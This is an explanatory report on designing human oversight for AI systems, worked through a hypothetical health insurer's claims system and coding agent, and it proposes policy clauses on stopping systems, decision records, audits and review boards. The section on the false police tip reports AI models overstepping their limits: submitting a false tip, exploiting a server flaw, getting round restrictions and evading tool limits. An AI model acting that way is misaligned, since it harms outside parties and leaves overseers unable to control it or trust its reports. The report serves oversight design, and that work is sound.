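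The duty officer needs a different test, a drill in which someone introduces a fault into a copy of the claims system and times how long she takes to notice the alert, decide what to do and halt the system. The real system approves about 120 claims an hour, so if she needs three hours to find the engineer with the right password, it will approve about 360 more claims.

The EDPS also recommends rotating reviewers between tasks so that they don't get too used to one. A nurse who moves from reviewing back surgery claims to cancer drug claims may be more alert but will know less about the treatment, so the insurer should rotate her only among types of claim for which she has passed the test.

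### Overriding one case and stopping the system

An override changes the result for one patient, while a stop affects all later claims, so they need different evidence. To override a denial, the nurse needs a fact about the case, such as the letter on page 31. To stop the system, she needs a reason to suspect that other patients are affected, such as a third denial in one morning that ignored a physiotherapist's letter.

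An operator who suspects a systemic problem will rarely have proof. The EDPS therefore recommends "stop-the-line" authority, which lets operators act on such a suspicion by pausing or halting the whole system without risk of reprisal. Toyota uses the same idea in its car factories. A worker who sees a defect can pull a cord to call a team leader without first finding the cause, and the line stops if they can't fix the problem in time.

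The insurer could let any nurse pause one type of denial, such as denials of back surgery, and require the duty officer to look into the pause within four working hours. The head of claims could argue against the pause but not lift it, and it would stand until someone who doesn't run the workflow had examined it.

Many pauses will be false alarms. If each of the 10 nurses wrongly paused one type of denial twice a year, the insurer would delay some letters by up to half a day 20 times a year. That does much less harm than a week of wrongful denials. Mistakenly pausing approvals would do more harm, because patients would wait for treatment they were entitled to. The insurer could therefore let only the duty officer pause approvals.

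A promise not to punish nurses for pausing the system won't protect them from a resentful manager, who can give them worse shifts without mentioning the pause. The insurer should leave pauses out of performance reviews and let someone outside the claims department hear complaints. If a manager demotes or moves a nurse within a year of a pause, the manager should have to show that the reason was unrelated.

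The duty officer also needs to be able to stop part of the system. If the insurer shut down the whole claims system, its reviewers could decide at most about 300 claims a day, and 900 of each day's 1,200 would wait. Stopping only the denials would let the system keep approving claims while the nurses decided the other 240 themselves. That would take at least 48 of their 60 hours, and probably more without the system's help. This is safe only if the fault doesn't also affect approvals.

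### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires models to accept shutdown. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that an authorised person must always be able to stop a model mid-task. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) lists this requirement among Nadella's seven rules for running AI models inside companies. Nadella also argues in his essay *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that the controls on what a model can access and do must sit outside the model.

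Nadella's approach is safer for the insurer because a stop command that the coding agent must carry out itself could fail when the agent is malfunctioning or an attacker has compromised it. The duty officer should be able to cancel the agent's passwords and cut its network access without relying on the agent.

Stopping the agent abruptly can also do damage. If the coding agent is converting customers' bank details to a new format, a stop could leave half of them unreadable to the payment software. The drill should therefore include restoring the last working version.

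The insurer's clause on pauses and stops could say:

> A reviewer who suspects that a fault affects other cases may pause that type of adverse output. The holder of stop authority examines the pause within four working hours, and it continues until she lifts it. She may stop all or part of any system without the workflow owner's consent, using controls that do not depend on the system itself. A stopped system restarts only when she confirms in writing that the fault no longer poses a risk. If the owner disagrees with her, the accountable executive decides and records the reasons. Nobody may penalise a person for a pause or stop made in good faith, even if it proves unnecessary.

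### When reviewers disagree

When the nurse and the doctor disagree about an urgent denial, a third person decides. That person should see both sets of reasons but not who wrote them, because someone who knows might side with the doctor because of rank, even when the nurse is right. If the dispute goes to a senior manager as the last resort, that manager should come from outside the claims department, because the department's budget depends on the result.

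The EDPS recommends a procedure for when a person disagrees with a system that reports high confidence in its output. Suppose the claims system gives a denial a 97% confidence score, and the nurse thinks the denial is wrong. The score deserves weight only if the insurer has compared such scores with actual results. If 30 of the last 100 denials with that score turned out to be wrong, it deserves very little weight. Even an accurate score describes a group of similar claims, and the nurse may have found a fact that makes this claim different.

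The nurse's decision on a routine denial should stand, regardless of the system's confidence. If she had to defend every override to a manager, confirming the denial would become easier, as happened in Poland's employment offices.

The policy also has to specify what happens while a case waits. Holding a change to the payment software is usually safe because the old version keeps running. Holding the denial of an urgent operation may not help the patient, since the hospital may refuse to operate until the insurer agrees to pay. The insurer could therefore agree to cover urgent treatment if nobody has made a final decision within 24 hours. It would pay for some treatment it isn't obliged to cover, but would also have a strong reason to keep a third doctor available.

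### When overrides make decisions worse

Giving reviewers more power to override a system can make decisions worse, because they may replace correct outputs with wrong ones. Some of the best evidence comes from bail judges who use risk scores. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in accuracy and fairness, and were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

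Overrides can add bias too. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where the law recommended release without a cash payment for defendants with low or moderate scores. Judges were more likely to override this recommendation for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

A judge may have aims that a risk score doesn't measure, such as keeping a parent at home with her children, so an override that looks inaccurate isn't always a mistake. But such aims can't easily justify treating similar defendants differently by race.

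The insurer's nurses could also introduce more errors than they correct. Suppose 24 of the 240 daily denials are wrong, and the nurses catch 60% of them but also overturn 10% of the correct denials. They stop about 14 wrongful denials and create about 22 wrongful approvals, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 24 to about 31. The insurer may still prefer this, because paying an invalid claim usually does much less harm than withholding surgery. But if the system improves until only 1.2 denials a day are wrong, the same nurses would stop fewer than one wrongful denial a day and create about 24 wrongful approvals.

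Taking away the power to override would also prevent good overrides, which can be the only protection when a system breaks down. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child abuse hotline where a technical fault led a risk tool to show some wrong scores. The staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the families, which may be why they did better than the participants in the heart-sound experiment.

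A better response is to keep the power and check how people use it, as the FSB suggests. If doctors re-examine 40 overrides of back surgery denials and agree with 35, the insurer should repair the system. If they agree with only five, the nurses may have misunderstood the terms of cover. The clause could read:

A reviewer may override any output in her queue. She gives equally specific reasons whether she confirms or overrides it. Each month, a qualified person from outside the workflow re-examines a random sample of confirmed and overridden outputs and tells reviewers the results. If most overrides of one type of case prove wrong, the owner retrains the reviewers and adds a second opinion for those cases until a new test shows improvement. The owner may not remove the power to override.

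### Who answers for the harm

Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for harm they cannot prevent. Such oversight would make the insurer's nurse what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its poor supervision of its drivers. Uber had earlier cut the staff in each test car from two people to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

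The driver was partly to blame, since she could have put her phone away. But Uber knew that people lose concentration when they watch a machine that rarely fails, and only Uber could have put a second person back in the car. A fair policy would hold each responsible for what they controlled.

At the insurer, a nurse is responsible for opening the file and recording honestly what she did. The head of claims is responsible for the workload, the duty officer for their response to an alert, and the executive for launching the system with the reviewers it had. If the vendor hid a known fault, the insurer can pursue the vendor, but it still owes the patient a correction.

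Moving blame upwards would still leave nurses answerable for their own work, though some managers will object that nurses who know about it will become careless. A more serious danger is that everyone above a nurse will claim not to have known about the problem.

The insurer can prevent this by having the executive sign a forecast before launch. If the system makes 24 wrongful denials a day and reviewers catch 60%, about 10 will still reach patients. Once she has accepted that figure in writing, she can't treat each of the 10 as a nurse's personal failure. She may also decide that 10 is too many and refuse to launch.

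An internal policy doesn't bind a court or a nursing regulator, so the insurer should also promise practical help:

> People are accountable for the decisions this policy allows them to make. Before launch, the accountable executive signs an estimate of how many errors will get past reviewers. After serious harm, an investigator from outside the workflow establishes who had the information, time and authority to prevent it. The company does not discipline a reviewer for an honest mistake in a review that met this policy. If she faces a lawsuit or a professional complaint over such a review, the company pays for her defence and discloses the workload, screens and test results that affected her decision.

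## What must be recorded and who audits it

An investigator who wants to know whether a nurse could have prevented a wrongful denial needs a record from the day she confirmed it. Suppose the insurer's log contains only the line "Claim 48213, denial approved, nurse 7, 10:42". The investigator can tell that someone using nurse 7's login approved the denial, but not whether that person spent 20 minutes with the medical file or clicked after four seconds.

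Kasneci and Kasneci warn that a record of human review may be poor evidence that an organisation could have detected or stopped the harm. A doctor signed Cigna's refusal to pay for the vitamin D test, and the dispute is about what Cigna's doctors did before they signed.

### Six fields of a decision record

A decision record is the stored evidence of what a reviewer saw, did and gave as reasons. In the back surgery case, the claims system overlooked the physiotherapist's letter on page 31. If the nurse caught the mistake, her record could look like this:

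| Field | Entry | What an auditor can test |
|---|---|---|
| Output and system version | Denial, "no physiotherapy"; version 4.2 | Whether the same version made the same mistake for other patients |
| Evidence shown | 60-page file as of that morning; nurse opened pages 1–34 | Whether the letter was there and whether she got to it |
| Reviewer's own finding | Patient completed physiotherapy; surgery is covered | Whether she formed a view of her own |
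| Action | Nurse 7 overrode the denial | Whether the patient's letter matches her decision |
| Reasons | Physiotherapist's letter of 3 May, page 31 | Whether that page supports the decision |
| Time | Opened 10:28, finding 10:40, action 10:42, letter sent 14:00 | Whether the review came first and was long enough to be possible |

The evidence field has to preserve the file as it was at the time of the decision. If the hospital sends the physiotherapist's letter two days after a denial, an auditor who opens the current file may blame the nurse for missing a letter she never had.

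The finding and the action are separate fields because they can differ. A nurse may conclude that a claim is valid and still confirm the denial because her manager dislikes overrides. If the log stores only her action, nobody will learn about the pressure. The record should also show whether she wrote her finding before or after she saw the system's recommendation.

The ICO's *Human review*, the UK regulator's audit guidance, similarly recommends logging what reviewers considered in making their final decision and anything they did to challenge or override the system.

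Software can fill in everything except the finding and the reasons, which saves the nurse time and makes a false record harder to create. Nobody should be able to edit an entry later, so a correction has to be a new, dated entry. Even with a complete record, seeded errors are needed to measure how many mistakes reviewers catch.

The coding agent needs a different record because most of its actions have no reviewer. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend storing the evidence behind each action, any signs of uncertainty at the time, and the specific rule that authorised it. The rule is especially useful to an auditor. If the agent changed a customer's address and the record contains no rule that allowed it, the insurer has found a gap in its permissions. Software outside the agent should write this record, because a malfunctioning agent may misreport what it did.

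### How much to record at each risk level

At Level 1, an automatic log of the output, version, user and time is enough, since a full record of every memo would waste time and storage. At Level 2, the insurer can keep the same log for every approved claim and a full record for those in the sample. Level 3 requires a full record of every case. At Level 4, each of the two reviewers completes a separate record, and the third person adds another if the two disagree.

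The insurer's staffing plan has to include time for writing records. If each reviewer takes one minute to write the finding and the reasons, the 216 routine denials, with one reviewer each, and the 24 urgent ones, with two each, will need 264 minutes of writing a day, or 4.4 hours. The plan leaves 7.2 hours a day for checking approvals. Unless the tested 12 minutes per case already include the writing, the number of approvals that reviewers can check each day will fall from 36 to 14.

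### Oregon's form

The State of Oregon asks for much less in its form of 16 June 2026, part of its policy on responsible AI use. The documentation for a proposed use must specify what people have to review, who may review it and who gives final approval. The state requires a log of reviewers and what they reviewed only "if deemed appropriate", and a process for auditing the log only if the use makes it necessary.

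For many uses, Oregon accepts approvals that employees already give in their ordinary work, such as signing off on a document or closing a ticket, and prefers them to new logging systems or parallel audit trails. That is reasonable for low-risk work. An emailed memo already shows who sent it and when, so a second log would add little.

The form also includes a test of personal responsibility. Before releasing an output, the reviewer should be able to say honestly that she is responsible for it and add, "If this is wrong, it's on me — and I'm okay with that." Some people will probably recheck a doubtful figure before they accept that responsibility.

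A completed form would prove that the agency had decided in advance who would review and approve the output, and the email or ticket would usually show who released it. Neither would prove that the person who released it checked any dates or amounts, or had time to. The form doesn't require them to sign the responsibility statement, so there may be no record that they considered it.

The statement is also unfair to a reviewer whose manager gives her 90 seconds per file. For denials, the insurer could use a statement of facts instead: "I opened the medical file, I had enough time to assess this claim, and I was free to reject the denial." An auditor can check each part against the records and the workload.

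Oregon also allows sampling for repetitive work, such as using AI to turn scanned pages into text, so checking a sample may count as sufficient human review of the whole batch. The form doesn't specify how large the sample must be or how many errors are acceptable, so an agency could check 20 pages out of 10,000 and report that it had reviewed the batch.

### Boilerplate and surveillance

Reviewers who have to justify every decision may soon start pasting in standard phrases. Longer forms can make this worse, because a nurse with ten boxes to fill has less time to read the medical file. Some repetition is harmless. "Duplicate of a claim paid on 4 March" may be a complete explanation, and reviewers could select reasons like this from a drop-down menu. For other denials, auditors can check a sample of the pages that reviewers cite. The insurer should delete any form field that no auditor has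 used in a year.

The complaint about surveillance is harder to answer. A record of every page a nurse opened, with times to the second, also shows when she took a break, how she worked on the day after a funeral and how much she has slowed since last year. A manager could use it to pressure her or build a case for dismissing her. If the company promises to limit how it uses the data, a new manager may not keep that promise.

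The insurer can reduce the danger by limiting what it collects and who sees it. Auditors need to know which pages were open, but they don't need keystrokes, webcam images or screen recordings. They can work with code numbers instead of names. Managers can get figures for the whole team, and the insurer would identify a nurse only to correct her cases, train her or investigate a suspected false record. It could delete the detailed timings after a year and keep the rest for appeals.

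Records can also protect nurses. If a patient's lawyer asks why a nurse missed a letter, the record may show that the hospital hadn't sent it yet, or that her manager had given her 45 files that day. Some staff will still dislike the system. The insurer should let them see their own records and should discuss the fields with them before launch.

The records describe patients' illnesses, so privacy matters too. The EDPS recommends hiding sensitive data that a reviewer doesn't strictly need. A decision record can also cite page 31 of a protected file instead of copying the page into a second database.

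### Internal and independent audits

The EDPS recommends periodic internal audits of decision logs, analysis of every override, and an independent third-party audit that also covers the people who oversee the system. It doesn't specify how often to do any of this. A monthly internal audit and a yearly outside one would be a reasonable start for the insurer. With only the yearly audit, a fault that began just after it could continue for almost 12 months.

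The internal auditor needs to understand claims but shouldn't report to the head of claims. The ICO expects reviewers to be independent and able to influence senior decisions, and wants their job descriptions to reflect this. The same should apply to auditors. An outside auditor is more independent, although the insurer still chooses and pays her. She would be harder to replace after a bad result if the accountable executive appointed her for a fixed term and a summary of her findings were published.

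Auditors should draw their own samples, starting from the letters that patients received. If they start from the decision records, they will miss any denial that has no record. The outside auditor should also repeat some of the internal auditor's checks, since auditors can become careless for the same reasons as reviewers.

This audit tests whether a real review took place. A record fails if the nurse didn't open the file, if the page she cited doesn't support her reason, or if the letter went out before she had finished. The audit doesn't establish whether the denial was right, so the insurer also needs the monthly re-examination by a qualified person, which takes much longer per case.

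### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the auditor checks 300 randomly chosen records and finds no failures. If 1% of all reviews were failures, the chance of all 300 passing would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The insurer can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1%. When a sample contains no failures, dividing three by the number of records checked gives approximately this upper limit.

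An auditor who samples 10% of the insurer's 240 daily denials would review 24 records a day and reach 300 in 12 or 13 working days. In Oregon's case, if all 20 sampled pages were correct, the error rate could still be as high as about 14%, or 1,400 pages in a batch of 10,000.

Even if an auditor finds no failures in a sample of 300 reviews, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. That would mean 48 failed reviews a month, which could cause a good deal of harm. The 1% limit assumes that the auditor notices every failure. If she notices only 80% of them, the limit rises to about 1.25%.

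The result is also much less precise for any one nurse or type of claim. Each of the 10 nurses would have about 30 records in the sample, and 30 clean records rule out only a failure rate above about 10%. One nurse could be rubber-stamping a tenth of her cases while the team as a whole stayed near 1%. Urgent denials are a bigger worry. If the auditor sampled 10% of them, she would see two or three a day and need about six months to reach 300. Checking half of them, 12 a day, would take 25 working days.

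Auditing 10% of the routine denials and half of the urgent ones means checking about 430 routine cases and 240 urgent ones a month. At five minutes for each reviewer's record, this takes 76 hours, or about half of one person's working time. The expense is small compared with the salaries of 10 reviewers.

The ICO recommends documenting the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance in a test plan. Setting the tolerance before anyone sees the results keeps managers from explaining away a bad month. A single failure is too low a threshold for investigating the whole workflow, because even if only 0.5% of reviews were failures, a sample of 300 would contain at least one 78% of the time. If the threshold were four failures, a workflow with a true failure rate of 0.5% would be investigated about 7% of the time, and one with a rate of 2% about 85% of the time.

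The insurer should still correct every failure it finds. The ICO recommends a process for reviewing decisions again, for example after the discovery of one rogue reviewer. If a nurse had recorded reviews that she never carried out, re-examining a month of her denials would take 96 hours at 12 minutes each. The ICO also suggests having a fallback and agreeing how long it can stand in while developers repair the system. The insurer's audit clause could set deadlines for both:

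Each month, an auditor from outside the workflow's reporting line checks a random sample of at least 10% of Level 3 decisions and half of Level 4 decisions. The auditor draws the sample from what the company sent out or did. An external auditor repeats the check every year with a separate sample. Both auditors report to the workflow owner, the accountable executive and the review board at the same time. The company corrects a wrong decision within one working day if it concerns urgent treatment, and within five working days otherwise. The workflow owner removes the cause within 30 days or stops using the system for that type of case.

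### The false police tip

Late on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model falsely claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. According to 102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), its task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms.

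Anthropic told the police that it had discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days after it happened. It informed them nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip had gone to spam and that the department never forwarded it to homicide investigators, which had nothing to do with Anthropic's own controls.

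Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after informing the police. The report groups the incidents into four categories: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It notified each agency and briefed the White House.

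Anthropic could quote what the model had typed into the police form, so it evidently had a record of the tip, but the record was of no use until someone read it. If a rule had required someone to check, by the end of the next working day, every form a model submits to an outside website, the tip would have come to light on Monday 20 July.

Reading logs at this scale is difficult. An earlier report, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests, which found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for an outside investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and they contained a fourth case, dating from January.

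Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Claude found no further cases as severe as the first four. Less than three weeks after publishing this result, the company discovered the false tip. Anthropic rates the tip as much less severe, so the discovery is consistent with the published result, but a search for serious break-ins can easily leave smaller harms unreported. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026) mentions that OpenAI is also searching old logs, going through roughly 50 petabytes of data to find out what its agents did.

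The insurer needs a list of events that someone always checks promptly, such as a message that the coding agent sends outside the company, a change to live payments or a denial letter with no matching review. Random sampling wouldn't be enough, because a 10% sample would have had only a one-in-ten chance of including the false tip. An automated filter can find the listed events in the logs, as long as someone regularly tests it for missed events.

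### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The nine days between discovery and notification are a separate problem, because a patient who has received a wrongful denial might cancel her operation in that time. The insurer may want to establish the facts before it alarms anyone, since a hasty notice can be wrong. It can still tell her at once that the denial may be wrong and that it is checking, then send a full explanation later.

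Strict deadlines can also tempt staff not to look for incidents, since the clock starts only when they discover one. The insurer should therefore measure the time from the event to its discovery as well as the time from discovery to notification. If staff overlooked an incident for 72 days, the first measure would show the delay even if they reported the incident within an hour of finding it. Kasneci and Kasneci include the average time to detection among their suggested indicators.

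The insurer's clause on incidents could say:

The workflow owner lists the events that a person must always examine by the end of the next working day, including every unapproved action that affects someone outside the company. Anyone who suspects that a system has caused harm tells the holder of stop authority the same day. The company informs the people affected within two working days of discovery, or the same day if treatment or money is at immediate risk, even if it does not yet know the cause. It informs regulators and the system's provider by the same deadline, or earlier if the law requires it. Within 20 working days, an investigator reports what happened, how long it went unnoticed and why.

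## How the policy changes workflow design and review-board decisions

The insurer's policy now covers everything from risk levels to incident reports, but it matters only if it changes what the insurer buys, builds and launches. A head of claims who has already signed the vendor's contract and announced a launch date could comply with much of the policy just by filling in forms.

### How written policies come to have no effect

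Researchers who study organisations call the general problem decoupling. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell distinguish two forms. The first is a gap between policy and practice, as when nurses are supposed to open the medical file and don't. The second is a gap between means and ends, as when nurses open every file and still miss most of the wrongful denials. Bromley and Powell think the second gap is now more common and does more damage. Organisations respond to it with ever more complicated structures and constant reforms, which often divert resources from their main work.

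Oversight policies often have no effect because organisations apply them too late. According to *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), organisations often treat the design of an AI system as a technical matter and assess its ethics separately or afterwards. By then changes are expensive. If a vendor's review screen can't display medical files and the launch is three weeks away, an insurer will probably let its nurses work from summaries.

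The US Department of Defense's rules for acquiring software have a similar gap. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applied those rules to a hypothetical AI system that helps select military targets. The department had plenty of guidance on responsible AI, but the rules contained no fixed check that human oversight was technically possible before the programme moved from planning to execution.

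A policy also has little effect if nobody can refuse a proposal. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026) reports interviews with people involved in ethics review at computer security conferences. A former chair argued that "if no one is ever rejected for unethical behavior", people who want to behave unethically have no incentive to stop.

Even when a review board refuses a project, people may change only what they write in reply. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) followed 25 papers that AI conferences had rejected after reviewers raised ethical concerns. Authors often answered the criticism at length and made partial concessions, but these were missing from later versions of the papers. This is a small sample from academic publishing, but a product team could just as easily promise a review board a better screen and never build it.

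Many companies measure compliance by counting completed forms, which rewards people for completing forms. Better forms may not help much. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) began as an effort to introduce better templates, checklists and audits at a technology organisation, but found a more pressing problem: staff felt the process had little to do with them and resisted it.

The wider research is somewhat more encouraging. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Awareness of responsible AI has grown, and more companies have routines and tools for it, but staff often lack training, organisational support and tools that suit their product. Most of the studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so there is little evidence on which company procedures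 reduce harm.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 has several of these weaknesses. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial products.

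Employers have a lot of control over whether New York City's AI hiring law applies to them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a person's conclusion. An employer whose recruiters give the score and the interview equal weight is therefore exempt. Outsiders can't check how an employer uses the score, so they can't tell whether an employer that publishes no audit is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues named their paper *Null Compliance* after this problem.

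Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for published audits for *Auditing the Audits* and found 116. These audits covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, although the law wouldn't cover all of it.

Local Law 144 also sets no pass mark. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The women's rate is 40% of the men's, far below the 80% that US regulators use as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination. The employer might face a discrimination claim, but the law lets it publish the result and keep using the tool.

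Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective". When his auditors made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible agency. The agency had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The agency had an official workbook for these checks but hadn't used it. It agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

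Employers now have more reason to take the law seriously. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's note from November, reports that the agency has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new division for research and analytics. Algorithmic decisions are among its early priorities. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

The city has also been slow to govern its own use of AI. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (Route Fifty, 2026) describes a separate audit by the comptroller, which found that by April the city had only partly carried out his 2023 recommendations. Some risk assessments were still voluntary, and the city relied on agencies to report their own AI tools. The city was also supposed to open an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June. It had budgeted for six positions but announced nothing further about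 the office's work.

### An oversight design before the money

The insurer has the most influence over a vendor before it signs the contract, so its policy should require an oversight design before anyone approves the purchase. The design would specify the risk levels, what reviewers will see, how long they will have, who can stop the system and how the insurer will test all this. The finance department would refuse to pay for a system that the review board hasn't approved.

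Some of the design will be guesswork, because nobody knows how long a review takes until nurses have used the screen. The board could approve a small trial budget first and the full purchase later.

Data protection law can also influence workflow design. Shoosmiths explains that UK restrictions on solely automated decisions gave organisations a reason to build real human involvement into their processes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removes much of that incentive but keeps the stricter conditions for sensitive data, including health data. A British health insurer would therefore still have a legal reason to involve its nurses before a decision is final.

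### Tests before release

The second control blocks the launch until the insurer has tested its review capacity and detection rate. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly want organisations to replace claims that a human is in the loop with explicit tests of what reviewers can do.

*READY or Not* (2026) proposes a way to do this for AI agents. It tests the agent and its reviewers together on cases set aside for that purpose. The organisation must either measure how often the review succeeds or state that it is assuming a figure. The results describe how reliable the combination is, how much work it creates for people and what it costs. A review board could use these results to compare two designs, which it can't do if both proposals merely promise human review.

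Before the system arrives, the insurer should also measure how well its nurses decide claims. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) recommends such a baseline for people who will oversee AI in finance. The insurer would need the baseline later to tell whether the nurses had lost skill, and couldn't collect it after they had worked with the system for a year.

### Enforcement in software

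Software can enforce some steps better than a manager can. The insurer's letter system could block any denial that lacks a complete decision record, or two separate records if the denial is urgent. A manager in a hurry would then have to ask for an exception instead of telling staff to skip a step.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that an approval step works only if a rejection changes what can happen next. It recommends checking this against a record of what the software did, and deliberately introducing the failures the step is supposed to stop. In one case it describes, a small program stopped enforcing an approval step because a file it needed was missing.

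The insurer could test its letter system every month by trying to send an invented patient a denial that nobody has reviewed. It should also switch off the database of decision records and see whether letters still go out. If the system can't find a record for any reason, it should hold the letter.

### Exceptions and changes

Every policy needs exceptions, because rules written in advance will sometimes be wrong. If a flood closes the insurer's office, the head of claims may need to bring in nurses who haven't passed the test yet. But a temporary exception can become permanent if nobody remembers to end it.

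Each exception should therefore have a named owner and an expiry date, when software should end it automatically. An owner who wants to renew it should have to report what happened while it was in force. Several requests for the same exception probably mean the insurer should change the rule. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* recommends accepting a policy change only with evidence, the owner's approval, tests showing that nothing else has broken, and a plan for reversing the change.

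Approval should also apply only to the system the board saw. The insurer already re-rates a workflow's risk after a significant change, but a workflow can keep the same risk level while its reviewers become much less effective. For example, a new model may make mistakes that are harder to spot, or a new contract may double the number of denials. The release clause could say:

> Nobody may buy or build a Level 3 or Level 4 system until the review board has approved its oversight design. Before testing, the board sets the maximum number of errors that reviewers may miss. The system may not go live until tests show that reviewers have enough capacity and that missed errors stay within this limit. Approval covers only the tested version, use and volume. The owner must repeat the affected tests before a change to any of these goes live. If volume exceeds the approved maximum, the excess cases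 wait. Every exception has a named owner, a written reason, a substitute safeguard and an expiry date within 90 days.

### How review boards work

Company AI ethics boards typically include ethicists, lawyers, social scientists, data scientists and business leaders, and sometimes outside advisers. According to *Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)* (2025), these boards write guidelines, review projects, recommend changes and investigate complaints. If a board can only recommend changes, executives may ignore its advice when following it would be expensive.

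In 2019, Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, accepted its outside ethics board's advice not to put face recognition on the cameras. In 2022, it announced plans for drones armed with Tasers to stop school shootings, although most of the board had recently voted against even a limited police trial of such drones. Within days, Axon had paused the project and nine board members had resigned.

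Microsoft has a more powerful system. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), its Responsible AI Council consists of corporate vice presidents from every part of the business, including engineering and sales. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the council. Its members have the authority to change a product, but many also run the businesses that want to launch it.

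The council holds quarterly oversight meetings, so it could hardly examine every case itself. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI reviews what the company calls sensitive uses. A proposal needs this review if the system could seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. One of Microsoft's examples is a system that prioritises access to healthcare, so the insurer's claims system would probably need a review too.

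Over the past year, Microsoft rewrote its internal rules, the Responsible AI Standard, and added the first chapter on how it deploys other companies' AI applications. Teams must assess each application before deployment and can't deploy any in a restricted category. For the others, teams document the remaining risk and their reasons for proceeding. People who supervise the applications must be able to override or halt them.

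The reviewers handled more than 450 sensitive-use cases between July 2025 and June 2026, and more than 1,900 since 2019. Over 30% of the 2025–26 cases involved AI agents or similar autonomy. Microsoft breaks these cases down by type but not by outcome, so it is unclear how often a review changed or stopped a project. Microsoft has said it declined to build and deploy specific AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk in its most advanced models that it can't sufficiently reduce.

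Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, went through a sensitive-use review. Microsoft tested whether attackers could manipulate it. The agent must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. Microsoft released it to a limited group in March 2026 and more widely in June. The company doesn't say which safeguards the reviewers demanded and which the team would have added anyway.

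For medical AI, *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025) recommends a formal meeting to decide whether a system is good enough to deploy. Someone with authority to decide for the business has to attend. If the system isn't good enough, the team sets new measures and repeats the assessment. A small company could adopt this without creating a permanent board.

The insurer's board could consist of the head of risk, a doctor, a nurse, an engineer, a lawyer and two outsiders, one of them a patient representative. It should publish its decisions as well as the number of cases it reviewed. A board that refuses nothing may be powerless, or it may have persuaded teams to fix bad designs early, so it should count changes too. Its clause could say:

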